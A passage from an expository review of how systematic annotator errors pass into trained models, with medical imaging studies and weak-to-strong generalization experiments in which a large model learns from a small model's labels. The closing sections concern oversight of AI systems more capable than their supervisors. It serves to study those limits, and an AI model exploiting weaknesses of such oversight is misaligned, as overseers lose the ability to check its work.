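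One kind of damage stayed fixed throughout training because the researchers introduced it beforehand, randomly giving a share of the images outlines that belonged to other images. This reduced the Dice score far more than discarding the same share of images, so even random mistakes can do considerable harm when they are large and the network is trained on them repeatedly.

The small loss from removing the left side is surprising, because a network that copied the error perfectly would outline only half of each tumour and have a Dice score about a third lower than with correct outlines. The loss was probably small because tissue on the left of a tumour looks much like tissue on the right. To copy the error, the network would have to work out where the middle of the tumour was. A network that judged tissue mainly by its appearance would receive conflicting labels for similar tissue and include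 much of the left side anyway. Networks copy a consistent error only as far as they can predict it from the image.

Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa (2019), in *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation*, compared labelling errors that all go in one direction with errors that go in both. They used MRI scans of 285 patients with brain tumours and damaged the tumour outlines in three ways: always enlarging them, always shrinking them, or enlarging or shrinking them at random for each slice. The table gives the scores without damage and with heavy damage. Precision is the share of the area marked by the network that is really tumour, and recall is the share of the tumour that the network marked.

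| Training outlines | Dice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.872 | 0.902 | 0.863 |
| Random mixture | 0.868 | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Always enlarged | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| Always shrunk | 0.836 | 0.944 | 0.772 |

A network trained on shrunken outlines misses 23% of the tumour area, compared with 14% for one trained on correct outlines. The Dice score falls by only 0.036, because the network also marks a smaller area of healthy tissue as tumour.

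The amount of enlargement or shrinkage varied at random from slice to slice, so the labels contained noise as well as a shared error. The network scored about 6% higher than a simulated model that reproduced the label errors in full, which suggests that it averaged out some of the random variation but kept the direction of the error.

Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa then changed the loss to counteract the error. For enlarged outlines, they used a version of the Dice loss that gives precision more weight than recall, which discourages the network from marking too much. When the damage was heavy, this raised the Dice score by around 1.5% over the ordinary loss. The method repairs only part of the damage and, like a lower threshold, requires the developer to know the direction of the error, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

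Heller, Dean and Papanikolopoulos found in *Imperfect Segmentation Labels* that errors at the edge of an organ harmed a network's accuracy much more than errors scattered across the image. The researchers trained three network designs on liver labels from CT scans, which they had altered until the labels' Dice overlap with the originals was 0.95, 0.90 or 0.85. One design, U-Net, scored 0.913 with unaltered labels and 0.918 when the researchers flipped randomly chosen voxels until the labels themselves scored 0.85. When they instead moved points on the outline towards or away from the liver's centre, again until the labels scored 0.85, U-Net scored only 0.752, which made it less accurate than the labels it had learned from.

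That result may not contradict the idea that noise cancels. The random movements averaged to zero, but the resulting outlines may not have averaged to the correct one. Heller and colleagues note that the edges were centred on the true outline when they made them jagged row by row, but not when they moved points on the outline. With jagged edges and the same overall damage, U-Net scored 0.806, which is better than 0.752 but still a substantial loss. When an edge is misplaced, neighbouring voxels are wrong together, so a network has less correct information nearby than it has around a single flipped voxel. Heller and colleagues did not deliberately bias the labels, but they expected models to copy an expert's bias.

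### Experiments with damaged categories

Where errors fall also matters when each image has a single category. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which 20% of the training labels were wrong. The network overcame the wrong labels when they were spread at random, but its accuracy dropped to 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar images. Random errors rarely outnumber the correct labels among similar images, whereas concentrated errors fill whole groups. A finding that most readers miss produces concentrated errors because the images that show it have something in common.

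Hibi and colleagues simulated chest X-ray readers whose errors were not concentrated in this way. Their training set had 500 X-rays of children with pneumonia and 500 normal ones, and they mislabelled up to a quarter of the images. For "random" errors, they changed labels in both directions. For "systematic" errors, they changed them in only one direction, for example by labelling up to half of the normal images as pneumonia. In both cases, they randomly chose which images to mislabel.

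They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For the ordinary network, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered the AUC by 0.0043 when the errors were random, 0.0045 when they were missed pneumonia and 0.0050 when they were false pneumonia. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Menon and colleagues' formula explains why the systematic errors were not much worse. Within each category, all images had the same chance of a wrong label, so the errors shifted the ideal scores without changing their order, and AUC depends only on order. Learning from 1,000 images with many wrong labels was still difficult under all three kinds of error. If half of the normal images carry the label "pneumonia", their ideal score is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would classify them almost arbitrarily, which AUC can't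 show.

Hibi and colleagues also tested a noise-robust loss. It penalises the network for giving different outputs for two randomly flipped copies of the same image, which discourages it from memorising individual labels. AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 with the penalty and from 0.65 to 0.79 without it. With the penalty, each percentage point of random errors lowered AUC by only 0.0006, while each point of false pneumonia labels still lowered it by 0.0037, although this difference could also be due to chance. None of the tests concentrated the errors on a recognisable kind of image, so the results do not contradict the researchers' expectation that a bias shared by all readers would be nearly impossible to correct.

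*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten noise-robust methods on seven medical datasets. The methods performed substantially worse when many labels were wrong or when the errors came from real annotation.

Networks tend to fit correct labels earlier than wrong ones, so many such methods keep the images whose labels have a low loss early in training and discard or relabel the rest. For a finding that most readers miss, this selection would favour the wrong labels. If the network outputs 0.3 for the subtle cases in the worked example, the loss is 1.20 for the label "abnormal" and 0.36 for "normal", so the method would tend to discard the 45 correct labels and keep the 105 wrong ones. Some methods also replace discarded labels with the network's predictions. The score of the subtle cases would then fall from 0.3 towards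 zero, and lowering the threshold would no longer recover them.

The benchmark's artificial errors are a poor test of this situation. To create image-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues trained a network on correct labels and used it to pick the most plausible wrong category for each image. But they drew each image's chance of a wrong label at random, regardless of its difficulty, so subtle cases were mislabelled no more often than plain ones. With only two categories, the procedure would amount to random flipping, since there is only one wrong category to choose.

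Even that mild dependence on the image seems to weaken some methods. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tests an image classifier whose final stage can represent only smooth patterns, so it cannot fit scattered wrong labels. With 30% or 50% of labels flipped at random, the classifier outperformed three competing methods on all six datasets. The paper claims no such advantage with image-dependent errors, for which it followed the procedure of Ma and colleagues. It attributes this to the errors partly following the images' appearance, which lets a smooth pattern reproduce them.

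### When unreliable annotators outnumber a reliable one

So far, all readers have been equally skilled. If their skill varies, a model might find what most of them miss by learning which readers are reliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested this with language models that answer multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, three simulated annotators each answered a separate share of the questions. One was correct 90% of the time, and the other two were each correct 10% of the time.

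On average, 37% of the labels were correct. With four possible answers, the correct one was still the most common, because the other 63% of labels were spread over three wrong answers. On one set of four-choice questions, the largest model reached 61% accuracy, compared with 72% when it learned from correct labels. With two possible answers, the wrong one was more common, and the model learned the majority's mistakes. Its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice set, was 26%, far worse than guessing, compared with 78% when it learned from correct labels.

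REALM estimates each annotator's reliability, from 0 to 1, during training. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess, and gives the model's answer more weight for annotators who seem more reliable. On PIQA, this raised accuracy from 26% to 76%.

The labels alone can't explain that recovery. Two of the three annotators were usually wrong, so a model that always gave the wrong answer and treated those two as reliable would fit the labels better than one that gave the right answer and treated the third as reliable. Most plausibly, the language model had learned many of the answers before this training, so its answers matched the reliable annotator's from the start. An imaging model that learns everything from readers' labels starts without such knowledge.

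Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowdworkers, who in one dataset had classified Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. From that dataset, they selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. A mid-sized model trained on every individual label was right 70.8% of the time. Training on majority votes reduced this to 66.6%, while REALM raised it to 73.1%. On a different dataset whose annotators were all about equally good, REALM brought almost no benefit.

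The readers in the worked example are also equally good, so a method that gives each reader one reliability value would weight them all equally. It would still treat the 150 subtle cases as images that most readers consider normal.

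## Have models trained on real reader labels inherited shared errors?

At least one model has inherited its readers' shared errors. A network trained on dermatologists' majority diagnoses repeated about two thirds of the majority's mistakes on new images, while the same kind of network trained on biopsy results repeated little more than a third. The evidence from prostate MRI is less clear. Studies of knee and breast images show how grading conventions and individual readers' habits can affect a model's output.

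### How to isolate inheritance

Experiments with artificial label errors can't settle this question, because the researcher decides how the errors depend on the image. To test real errors, a researcher could train the same network design twice on the same images, once with readers' labels and once with an outside reference such as biopsy results. The researcher would then score both networks against the outside reference on new images, separately for those that readers got right and those they got wrong.

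The separate scores are needed because two label sources can differ in more than shared error. Readers' labels may simply be noisier, or the readers may have missed findings that don't show on the image at all. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Images readers got right | Images readers got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network inherits readers' errors | Little difference between the networks | Network trained on the outside reference does much better |
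| Readers' labels are noisier | Network trained on the outside reference does better | It does better here too |
| The finding is invisible | Little difference | Both networks do badly |

### Skin lesions labelled by vote or by biopsy

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. The study used 804 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half of them melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and half nevi (ordinary moles). Biopsy results provided the first set of labels. Dermatologists at German university hospitals then diagnosed the lesions from the photographs, an average of 21 per image, and their majority decision became the second set.

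The majority of dermatologists mistook 141 of the 402 melanomas for moles and 136 of the 402 moles for melanomas, so about 34% of the majority labels were wrong. Because so many dermatologists judged each image, most of their random errors cancelled out. These mistakes were therefore shared errors, except for close votes that could have gone either way.

The researchers took a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it on one set of labels or the other. They tested it on 384 of the images, always keeping the test images out of training, and repeated the procedure ten times. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the last two are calculated from them.

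| | Trained on dermatologists' votes | Trained on biopsy results |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the votes | 75.0% | 64.5% |
| Agreement with biopsy | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| Right about the 250 images the majority got right | 80% | 79% |
| Right about the 134 images the majority got wrong | 35% | 63% |

The arithmetic works because there are only two possible diagnoses. Where the majority was right, a correct answer agrees with both the vote and the biopsy. Where the majority was wrong, a correct answer agrees with the biopsy and contradicts the vote. If w is the share of images that the majority got wrong and y is the network's accuracy on them, then

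agreement with biopsy − agreement with votes = w(2y − 1)

Here w is 134/384, or 0.349. For the network trained on votes, the left side is 0.642 − 0.750 = −0.108, which gives y = 0.35. For the network trained on biopsies, the left side is +0.093, which gives y = 0.63.

The two networks were about equally good on the images that the majority had diagnosed correctly. The difference between them came from the other 134, as we would expect if models inherit the errors that readers share.

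If the dermatologists' mistakes had been unrelated to what the images showed, the network could not have reproduced them on images it had never seen, and it would have lost accuracy on both groups. This many wrong labels can harm a network. *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels*, a study of tissue slides, found that networks could compensate for wrong labels in a yes-or-no task only when no more than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

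The biopsy-trained network correctly classified about 63% of the lesions that the dermatologists had misdiagnosed. Guessing would have been right about half the time, and the difference is about three times the sampling error. The photographs therefore contained information that the dermatologists had not used, or had used wrongly, and a network could learn some of it from about 700 training images with biopsy labels. The network still did worse on these lesions than on the others, so some of them were probably hard for any observer.

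The network trained on votes did not outperform its labellers as a group. Its accuracy was 64.2%, close to the majority vote's 65.1% on the same test images. The biopsy-trained network was nearly 10 points more accurate than the vote-trained one, but it would have looked more than 10 points worse if the votes had served as the reference standard.

This collection includes only lesions that someone found suspicious enough to biopsy. Hekler and colleagues point out that such lesions are unusually difficult and expect accuracy to rise if easier ones are added. If so, inherited errors would affect a smaller share of patients in ordinary practice than they did here. But the selection also hides errors, because a melanoma that looked harmless to everyone would not have been biopsied.

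The earlier example of 1,000 diseased images shows how strong that second effect can be. The model in that example finds only the plain cases. Suppose a patient has a biopsy only if a single reader calls the image abnormal. The biopsies then confirm 766 cases, 720 of them plain. The model's sensitivity is 94% on these patients, although it finds only 80% of all the disease.

The skin experiment used one network design and a small collection of images. Its published figures do not separate the 134 images into melanomas the network missed and moles it wrongly called melanomas. The experiment also trained the network on votes instead of single-reader labels, although in theory both lead to the same answers at a threshold of one half.

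### Prostate cancers that radiologists missed

When surgeons remove a cancer patient's whole prostate, a pathologist can examine it slice by slice and find tumours that nobody noticed on the MRI scan. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, compared label sources using 115 such patients. They trained four network designs on scans from 75 patients and tested them on the other 40.

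Radiologists drew one set of labels before surgery, during routine care. Another came from a pathologist, who outlined cancer on images of the removed prostate, and software transferred these outlines to the MRI scan. A third came from a program that had learned to recognise cancer in prostate tissue. Among the 40 test patients, the radiologists had outlined 30 tumours and the pathologist 48. The radiologists' outlines were also smaller, averaging about 75% of the volume of the pathologist's outlines.

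The table gives each network's AUC for detecting cancer, with the pathologist's outlines as the reference.

| Network design | Radiologists' labels | Pathologist's labels | Tissue program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPCNet | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| U-Net | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Branched U-Net | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that models trained on radiologists' labels performed worse. That holds for SPCNet, the design they chose for closer study, but two of the four designs did better with the radiologists' labels than with the pathologist's. With only 40 test patients, each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for the tissue program's labels is somewhat stronger, since three of the four designs did better with them than with the radiologists'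 labels.

The differences were small partly because the researchers had already corrected some of the radiologists' errors. They kept an outline as a cancer label only if the tissue inside it contained cancer, which removed the false alarms. That left missed tumours and outlines that were too small. Some of these gaps came from saving time rather than from errors of perception, because both the radiologists and the pathologist often outlined a tumour on some slices and skipped it on others.

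Invisible tumours probably matter more here than in the skin study. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of prostate tumours are invisible or barely visible on MRI. Even with a correct label, the network has nothing on such a scan to connect with the cancer. The study's results fit this explanation, because the networks' outlines overlapped best with the radiologists' outlines, even when the networks had learned from pathology. The researchers suggest that the cancers radiologists notice are the ones that stand out on the scan.

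SPCNet was also tested on 275 patients who had had a biopsy but had not had the prostate removed. The only reference for these patients was the radiologists' outlines, confirmed by biopsy. This time the network trained on radiologists' labels did better, with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the one trained on the pathologist's labels. Both had a sensitivity of 70%, but specificity was 85% for the first and 73% for the second. The second network's extra positive calls counted as mistakes under this reference, whether they were false alarms or cancers that the radiologists never outlined.

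To find out whether the networks inherited the radiologists' misses, the researchers would need to score the networks separately on the tumours that the pathologist found but the radiologists did not. Those tumours would also have to be visible on the scan, which other radiologists could judge once they knew where to look.

### What a grading scale leaves out

A shared error can also come from the question readers answer. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a five-level scale, based on features such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint. The scale comes from decades-old research on white British patients. In a large American study of people with arthritis or a high risk of it, researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray and compared its predictions with the radiologists' grades.

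On X-rays from 1,295 patients who were not in the training data, the radiologists' grades accounted for 10% of the variation in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 16%. Black patients reported pain 10.6 points higher than other patients did on a 100-point scale. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%.

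This study changed both what the labels measured and where they came from. The network learned to predict pain, but the radiologists had been grading visible arthritis. A radiologist who applied the scale perfectly would still have predicted pain less well than the network did. The comparison therefore shows that the grading scale leaves out something in the image that is related to pain, but it provides little evidence about misreading.

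The network's finer scale does not explain its advantage. Its predictions still accounted for 15% of the variation in pain when the researchers cut them into five levels to match the grades. The predictions also remained useful within each racial group, so the network was not merely recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers could not determine which features of the knee it relied on.

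A network trained on the grades would learn to ignore these features, however many radiologists did the grading. The researchers trained such a network as a check on their method, and it learned the grading convention closely enough that its output accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades.

Patients' pain reports also contain errors. Pain depends on stress, other illnesses and much else that X-rays don't show, and most of the variation in pain remained unexplained. But if these errors are unrelated to the knee's appearance, the network can average them out, so they harm training less than the grading scale's omission of relevant features does.

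### How a reader's scale reaches the final score

Researchers can trace readers' personal habits without an outside reference by training networks on different readers' labels and comparing the results. Squires, Harkness and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of variable labels on deep learning models*, did this for breast density, the share of dense tissue in a mammogram. Their data covered 39,357 women. Two readers from a pool of 19 had marked each mammogram's density on a line from 0 to 100%, and some readers gave much higher scores than others.

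In the first experiment, a fixed network converted each mammogram into 2,208 features, and the researchers fitted only the final step, a weighted sum of those features, to the readers' scores. They fitted this step separately to two readers' scores for the same images. Each set of predictions followed the distribution of the scores it was fitted to, so a model fitted to a reader who tended to give high scores also tended to give high scores.

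When 13 readers' scores were pooled, predictions typically differed from individual scores by 11.6 points. The difference averaged 9.6 points when each reader's images were handled separately, even though each model had far fewer images to learn from. Part of the improvement came from the test itself, because one reader's scores are more consistent than a mixture of several readers' scores.

The second experiment tested whether differences between readers also affect the features a network learns. Squires and colleagues trained one network on the average of the two readers' scores. Another had 13 outputs, one for each reader, so that it could adjust to a reader's scale in its final step without changing its features. The researchers then replaced the final step of each network with a new weighted sum, fitted to the same scores for both.

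The two networks performed almost identically, scoring 0.846 and 0.850 on a scale where 1 means that predictions rank the images in exactly the same order as the readers' scores. Their predictions typically differed by 2.0 points, about as much as those from two training runs of the first network (2.1). The readers' different scales strongly affected the final step but barely changed the features.

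This makes sense if a strict reader and a lenient one rank mammograms in much the same order, because a network then needs the same features to predict either one's scores. A comparison of women with breast cancer and matched women without it also gives some outside support, since predictions based on each of the 13 readers' scores were related to cancer risk.

If every reader ignored a sign, training would not have led either network in the second experiment to develop a feature for it, because both learned from the same pool of readers. The similarity of their features is therefore good evidence about differences in scale, but it cannot show that a network keeps the information needed to correct a shared error.

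### One expert for every training tumour

In *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes*, Matsoukas, Bou I Hernandez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to outline tumours in mammograms from the CSAW-S dataset. A single radiologist, Expert 1, had outlined the tumours in all 312 images available for developing the networks. Two more radiologists, Experts 2 and 3, also outlined the tumours in the 26 test images.

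These networks are therefore trained to draw what Expert 1 would draw. If this radiologist habitually leaves a narrow margin around each tumour, the network's ideal output includes that margin, because no other reader's outlines offset it.

If the networks had copied Expert 1's habits, they should have matched that radiologist's test outlines better than the others'. One network had learned only from the tumour outlines, and another had also learned to mark skin, muscle and other anatomy, which people without medical training had labelled. Both matched Expert 3's test outlines better than Expert 1's.

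In CSAW-S, therefore, one reader's habits became the target, but there is no clear evidence that the networks reproduced them. The test set was small, and the networks agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another, so the networks' own mistakes may have hidden any habits they had learned. Expert 3's outlines may also have been easier to match. The networks described earlier, which were trained on one rater's outlines of brain lesions, are better evidence of copying.

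Matsoukas and colleagues found that the additional anatomy labels made the network less dependent on Expert 1's view. These labels may have helped it recognise tumours by their surroundings, but they don't show where another radiologist would draw the edge.

Even the reference that combines all three experts' markings may miss a tumour. It counts a region as tumour if at least two of them marked it. Every patient in the collection had breast cancer, but the reference for one of the published test images shows no tumour.

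### How far can a small trusted set help?

Biopsies and long-term follow-up are expensive, so a developer may be able to get trusted labels for only a few hundred images. The simplest way to use those images is to test the model on them. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, a study of models that detect hardened plaque on dental X-rays, found that errors in the training labels reduced performance, but the full reduction showed only when the test labels were accurate.

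The number of trusted labels needed depends mainly on how many images the readers got wrong. In the skin study, the two networks differed by 28 percentage points on such images. With 25 misdiagnosed images, a difference of that size would be about twice its sampling error. About 70 biopsied lesions would include that many, since the dermatologists' majority vote was wrong for about a third of the lesions.

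Screening requires far more. If 1% of the women have cancer and readers miss a fifth of the cancers, a study would need about 12,500 women, 125 of them with cancer, to include 25 missed cancers. The missed cancers would also have to be identified independently of the original reading, for example through later diagnoses, as in the Norwegian review of earlier mammograms.

Trusted labels can also correct a model, and the skin study shows that a modest number may be enough. A network that imitated the dermatologists' votes perfectly would classify 65% of the test lesions correctly, no matter how many images it had learned from. With about 700 biopsy labels, the study's network reached 74%.

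Developers would prefer to combine a small trusted set with a large reader-labelled one. Squires and colleagues suggest training a network's features on a large collection and refitting the final step on a small local one. They did not test this, but in their first experiment, fitting the final step to 2,000 images instead of about 77,000 increased the typical error only from 9.4 to 10.3 points.

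Refitting should work well when readers share an error of scale, such as rating every breast too dense. It can correct a missed finding only if the network's features already distinguish that finding from healthy tissue. Features learned from the labels of readers who overlook the finding may not, but features learned from other tasks or from everyday photographs might. If the network's features don't distinguish the finding, the developer has to retrain more of the network, which takes more trusted labels. None of the skin, prostate and knee comparisons, which date from 2020 and 2021, tested how much a small trusted set adds to a large set of reader labels.

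Which images go into the trusted set matters as much as how many. In the example with 1,000 diseased and 9,000 healthy images, biopsies of 100 patients whose images score 0.3 would find about 25 subtle cases, and the network could begin to learn what distinguishes them. A random sample of 100 from all 10,000 patients would contain only one or two subtle cases.

Researchers can't use the model's scores to find the practically invisible cases, because these score the same as clearly healthy images. Following up every patient would eventually identify them, but correcting their labels would improve the model only if the images contain some sign of disease that readers have failed to recognise.

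## When does a strong model exceed a weak supervisor, and when does it copy it?

A strong model outperforms a weak supervisor when it cannot predict the supervisor's mistakes from the input, but it copies those it can predict. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on language models, where researchers can choose the supervisor and check every label against a correct answer.

The question matters because developers train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers, then adjusting the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This works while people can tell which answer is better. But if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, the people judging the code might be less capable than the model.

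In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI proposed studying this problem with a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable system. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

### One supervisor and the performance gap

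The researchers first train the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset. The supervisor then labels the other half, making some mistakes, and the large model, the strong student, learns from those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done, and they call this copy's score the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

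PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that is only as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that is as accurate as it would have been with correct labels has a PGR of 1.

Learning from a single weak model is harder than learning from many readers. When sixty radiologists divide up a collection of scans, one radiologist's habits offset another's. Here one model supplies every label, so nothing offsets its errors. It also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so it makes no one-off slips, and all of its error is what we would call shared error among readers.

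A student that had unlimited data and could reproduce the supervisor would minimize its training loss by giving the supervisor's own label for every input. Burns and colleagues note that PGR would then be zero. The student can therefore improve on the supervisor only if it doesn't fit the labels perfectly. With limited data, it averages the labels of inputs that it represents similarly, much as an imaging network does.

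### How much students recover

On 22 language datasets, which the researchers converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

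A positive PGR doesn't always mean that the labels helped. Training on puzzle labels from a much weaker supervisor made some student models worse at chess, which they had already learned from recorded games.

A smaller test with photographs is closer to medical imaging. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly classified 56.6% of the test images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The students were two networks that had learned to represent images with DINO, a training method that uses no labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a final classification step on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images.

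| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap (ResNet-50) | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger gap (ViT-B/8) | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their supervisor. The second was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because it could have gained much more from correct labels. The test also shows that a student's advantage can come from pictures alone, since the DINO networks were pretrained without category labels, whereas the GPT-4 models had probably been trained on text resembling many of the language questions. With 1,000 categories, however, a supervisor's correct labels can outnumber any one wrong label more easily than they can on a yes-or-no finding.

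The basic result also holds for models not made by OpenAI. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, found consistent gains on 21 language datasets using Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B.

### The same error rate with different results

To find out why gains varied, Burns and colleagues changed the kind of mistakes in the labels. One experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers. A language model had converted each question into a long list of numerical features. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, which add up the weighted features and answer "correct" if the total is high enough.

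Each supervisor could use only the first part of the list, for example the first 300 features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features no weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

In this setting, the students gained little. They also agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, which is a sign of copying. If a supervisor is right about 700 of 1,000 questions and the student agrees with it on 800, at least 100 of those shared answers must be wrong.

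The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, and flipped enough of these at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Nothing in a question revealed whether its label had been flipped, and the students became substantially more accurate than the labels they learned from.

A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor with 300 features. The student came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, having removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

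In another experiment, the researchers went back to full language models. For each dataset, they prepared several sets of labels, each with as many mistakes as a real weak model had made. One set had mistakes on random questions. Others had them on the longest questions, the shortest, those where the ceiling model was least sure, or those it got right with the most confidence.

The students' results varied widely. Students trained on labels with random mistakes often kept improving throughout training. Those trained on a real weak model's mistakes often improved at first and then began to copy them. Students copied much faster when the mistakes fell on the longest questions, since length is easy to detect. In imaging, the equivalent would be a reader who mislabels every chest X-ray that shows a pacemaker.

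In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating the weak model's answer, so the student could match its training labels by copying that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. Training images in which a radiologist had drawn an arrow beside every finding would create the same problem, because a network could match the labels by detecting the arrows.

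### When an error is predictable

An error is predictable if the student can predict it from the input. For a yes-or-no finding, the student must be able to recognise a kind of image on which most of the labels are wrong, not just some of them.

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 images and gets 200 wrong. The student can recognise certain kinds of image, and all images of one kind have the same correct label. The student can't tell images of the same kind apart, so it gives them all the label the supervisor used most often for that kind.

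| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Images the student gets right |
|---|---|
| A fifth of every kind | 1,000 |
| 200 of the 500 images of one kind | 1,000 |
| 200 of the 300 images of one kind | 700 |
| All 200 images of one kind | 800 |

The supervisor is right about 800 images in every row. In the third row, the student does worse than the supervisor because it extends the supervisor's mistake to 100 images that the supervisor labelled correctly.

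A student that can tell more images apart can be less accurate. In the second row, the student corrects all 200 mistakes because it can't tell those images from the other 300. If it could, it would learn the mistakes and get only 800 right. How far a student copies an error therefore depends on which images it can tell apart as well as on the supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for a simple class of students.

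Whether readers share an error and whether a student can predict it are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | The student can predict the error | The student cannot predict the error |
|---|---|---|
| Most readers share it | Most readers overlook faint fractures that look alike. The student learns to call them normal. | All readers see the same earlier reports and repeat their occasional typing mistakes. The student never sees the reports, and the mistakes cancel across similar images. |
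| One reader makes it | A lenient reader labels every image from one scanner. The student learns to be lenient with that scanner's images. | A tired reader clicks the wrong button. The mistake cancels across similar images. |

The typing mistakes are an exception to the rule that averaging cannot remove a shared error. If a hundred readers all trust the same report, they will all repeat its mistake on that image. The student model also averages over other images, most of which had correct reports, so it can correct an error that no panel of those readers would notice.

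Such errors may be uncommon among radiologists, because most causes of shared error described earlier depend on what the image looks like. Many of the dermatologists' mistakes in the skin lesion study evidently depended on this too.

### Longer training and larger students

Copying can increase during training. On the chatbot preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell before it had finished its first pass through the examples. It was learning the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels, since it had not yet seen any label twice. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also warn, on theoretical grounds, that too much optimisation can make a student rely too heavily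 on its supervisor.

Early stopping guided by single-reader labels works less well against copying than against memorising, because those labels contain the same predictable mistakes as the training labels. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that PGR was about 10 percentage points higher when they chose the best stopping point using the correct labels instead of the supervisor's. A developer would need some trusted labels to find that point.

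Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least when it has limited data to learn from. A large model may also more easily use what it learned about the question during pretraining.

That prior knowledge is the basis of their most successful remedy for the language datasets, the confidence loss. Ordinary training pulls the student's output towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current answer:

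target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

The student's answer counts as 1 if its output is above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards "yes". With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.80. The student can then keep its answer and become more confident in it. The researchers start α at zero and raise it during the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor.

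With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. When the question included the supervisor's answer, average PGR was only 0.046, although some tasks still improved noticeably. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training method, with mostly negative results. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

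The confidence loss could harm an imaging model that has learned about disease only from its readers. In the earlier worked example, such a model's own answer for the subtle cases is "normal", so with α at 0.5 the ideal score for those cases would fall from 0.3 to 0.15.

Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of the examples in each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. In a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer, the same rule would count many healthy women as positive.

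A student model that has copied mistakes can still have learned useful features. On a selection of the language datasets, the researchers trained a large model on weak labels and then fitted a new final step using correct labels. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% when they fitted the final step without the weak training and 82% when they trained the whole model on correct labels. The result supports combining many reader labels with a trusted set, although it does not show that a few hundred trusted labels would be enough.

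### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student cannot correct its supervisor on a question that they both get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. For yes-or-no answers, the measure is

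similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

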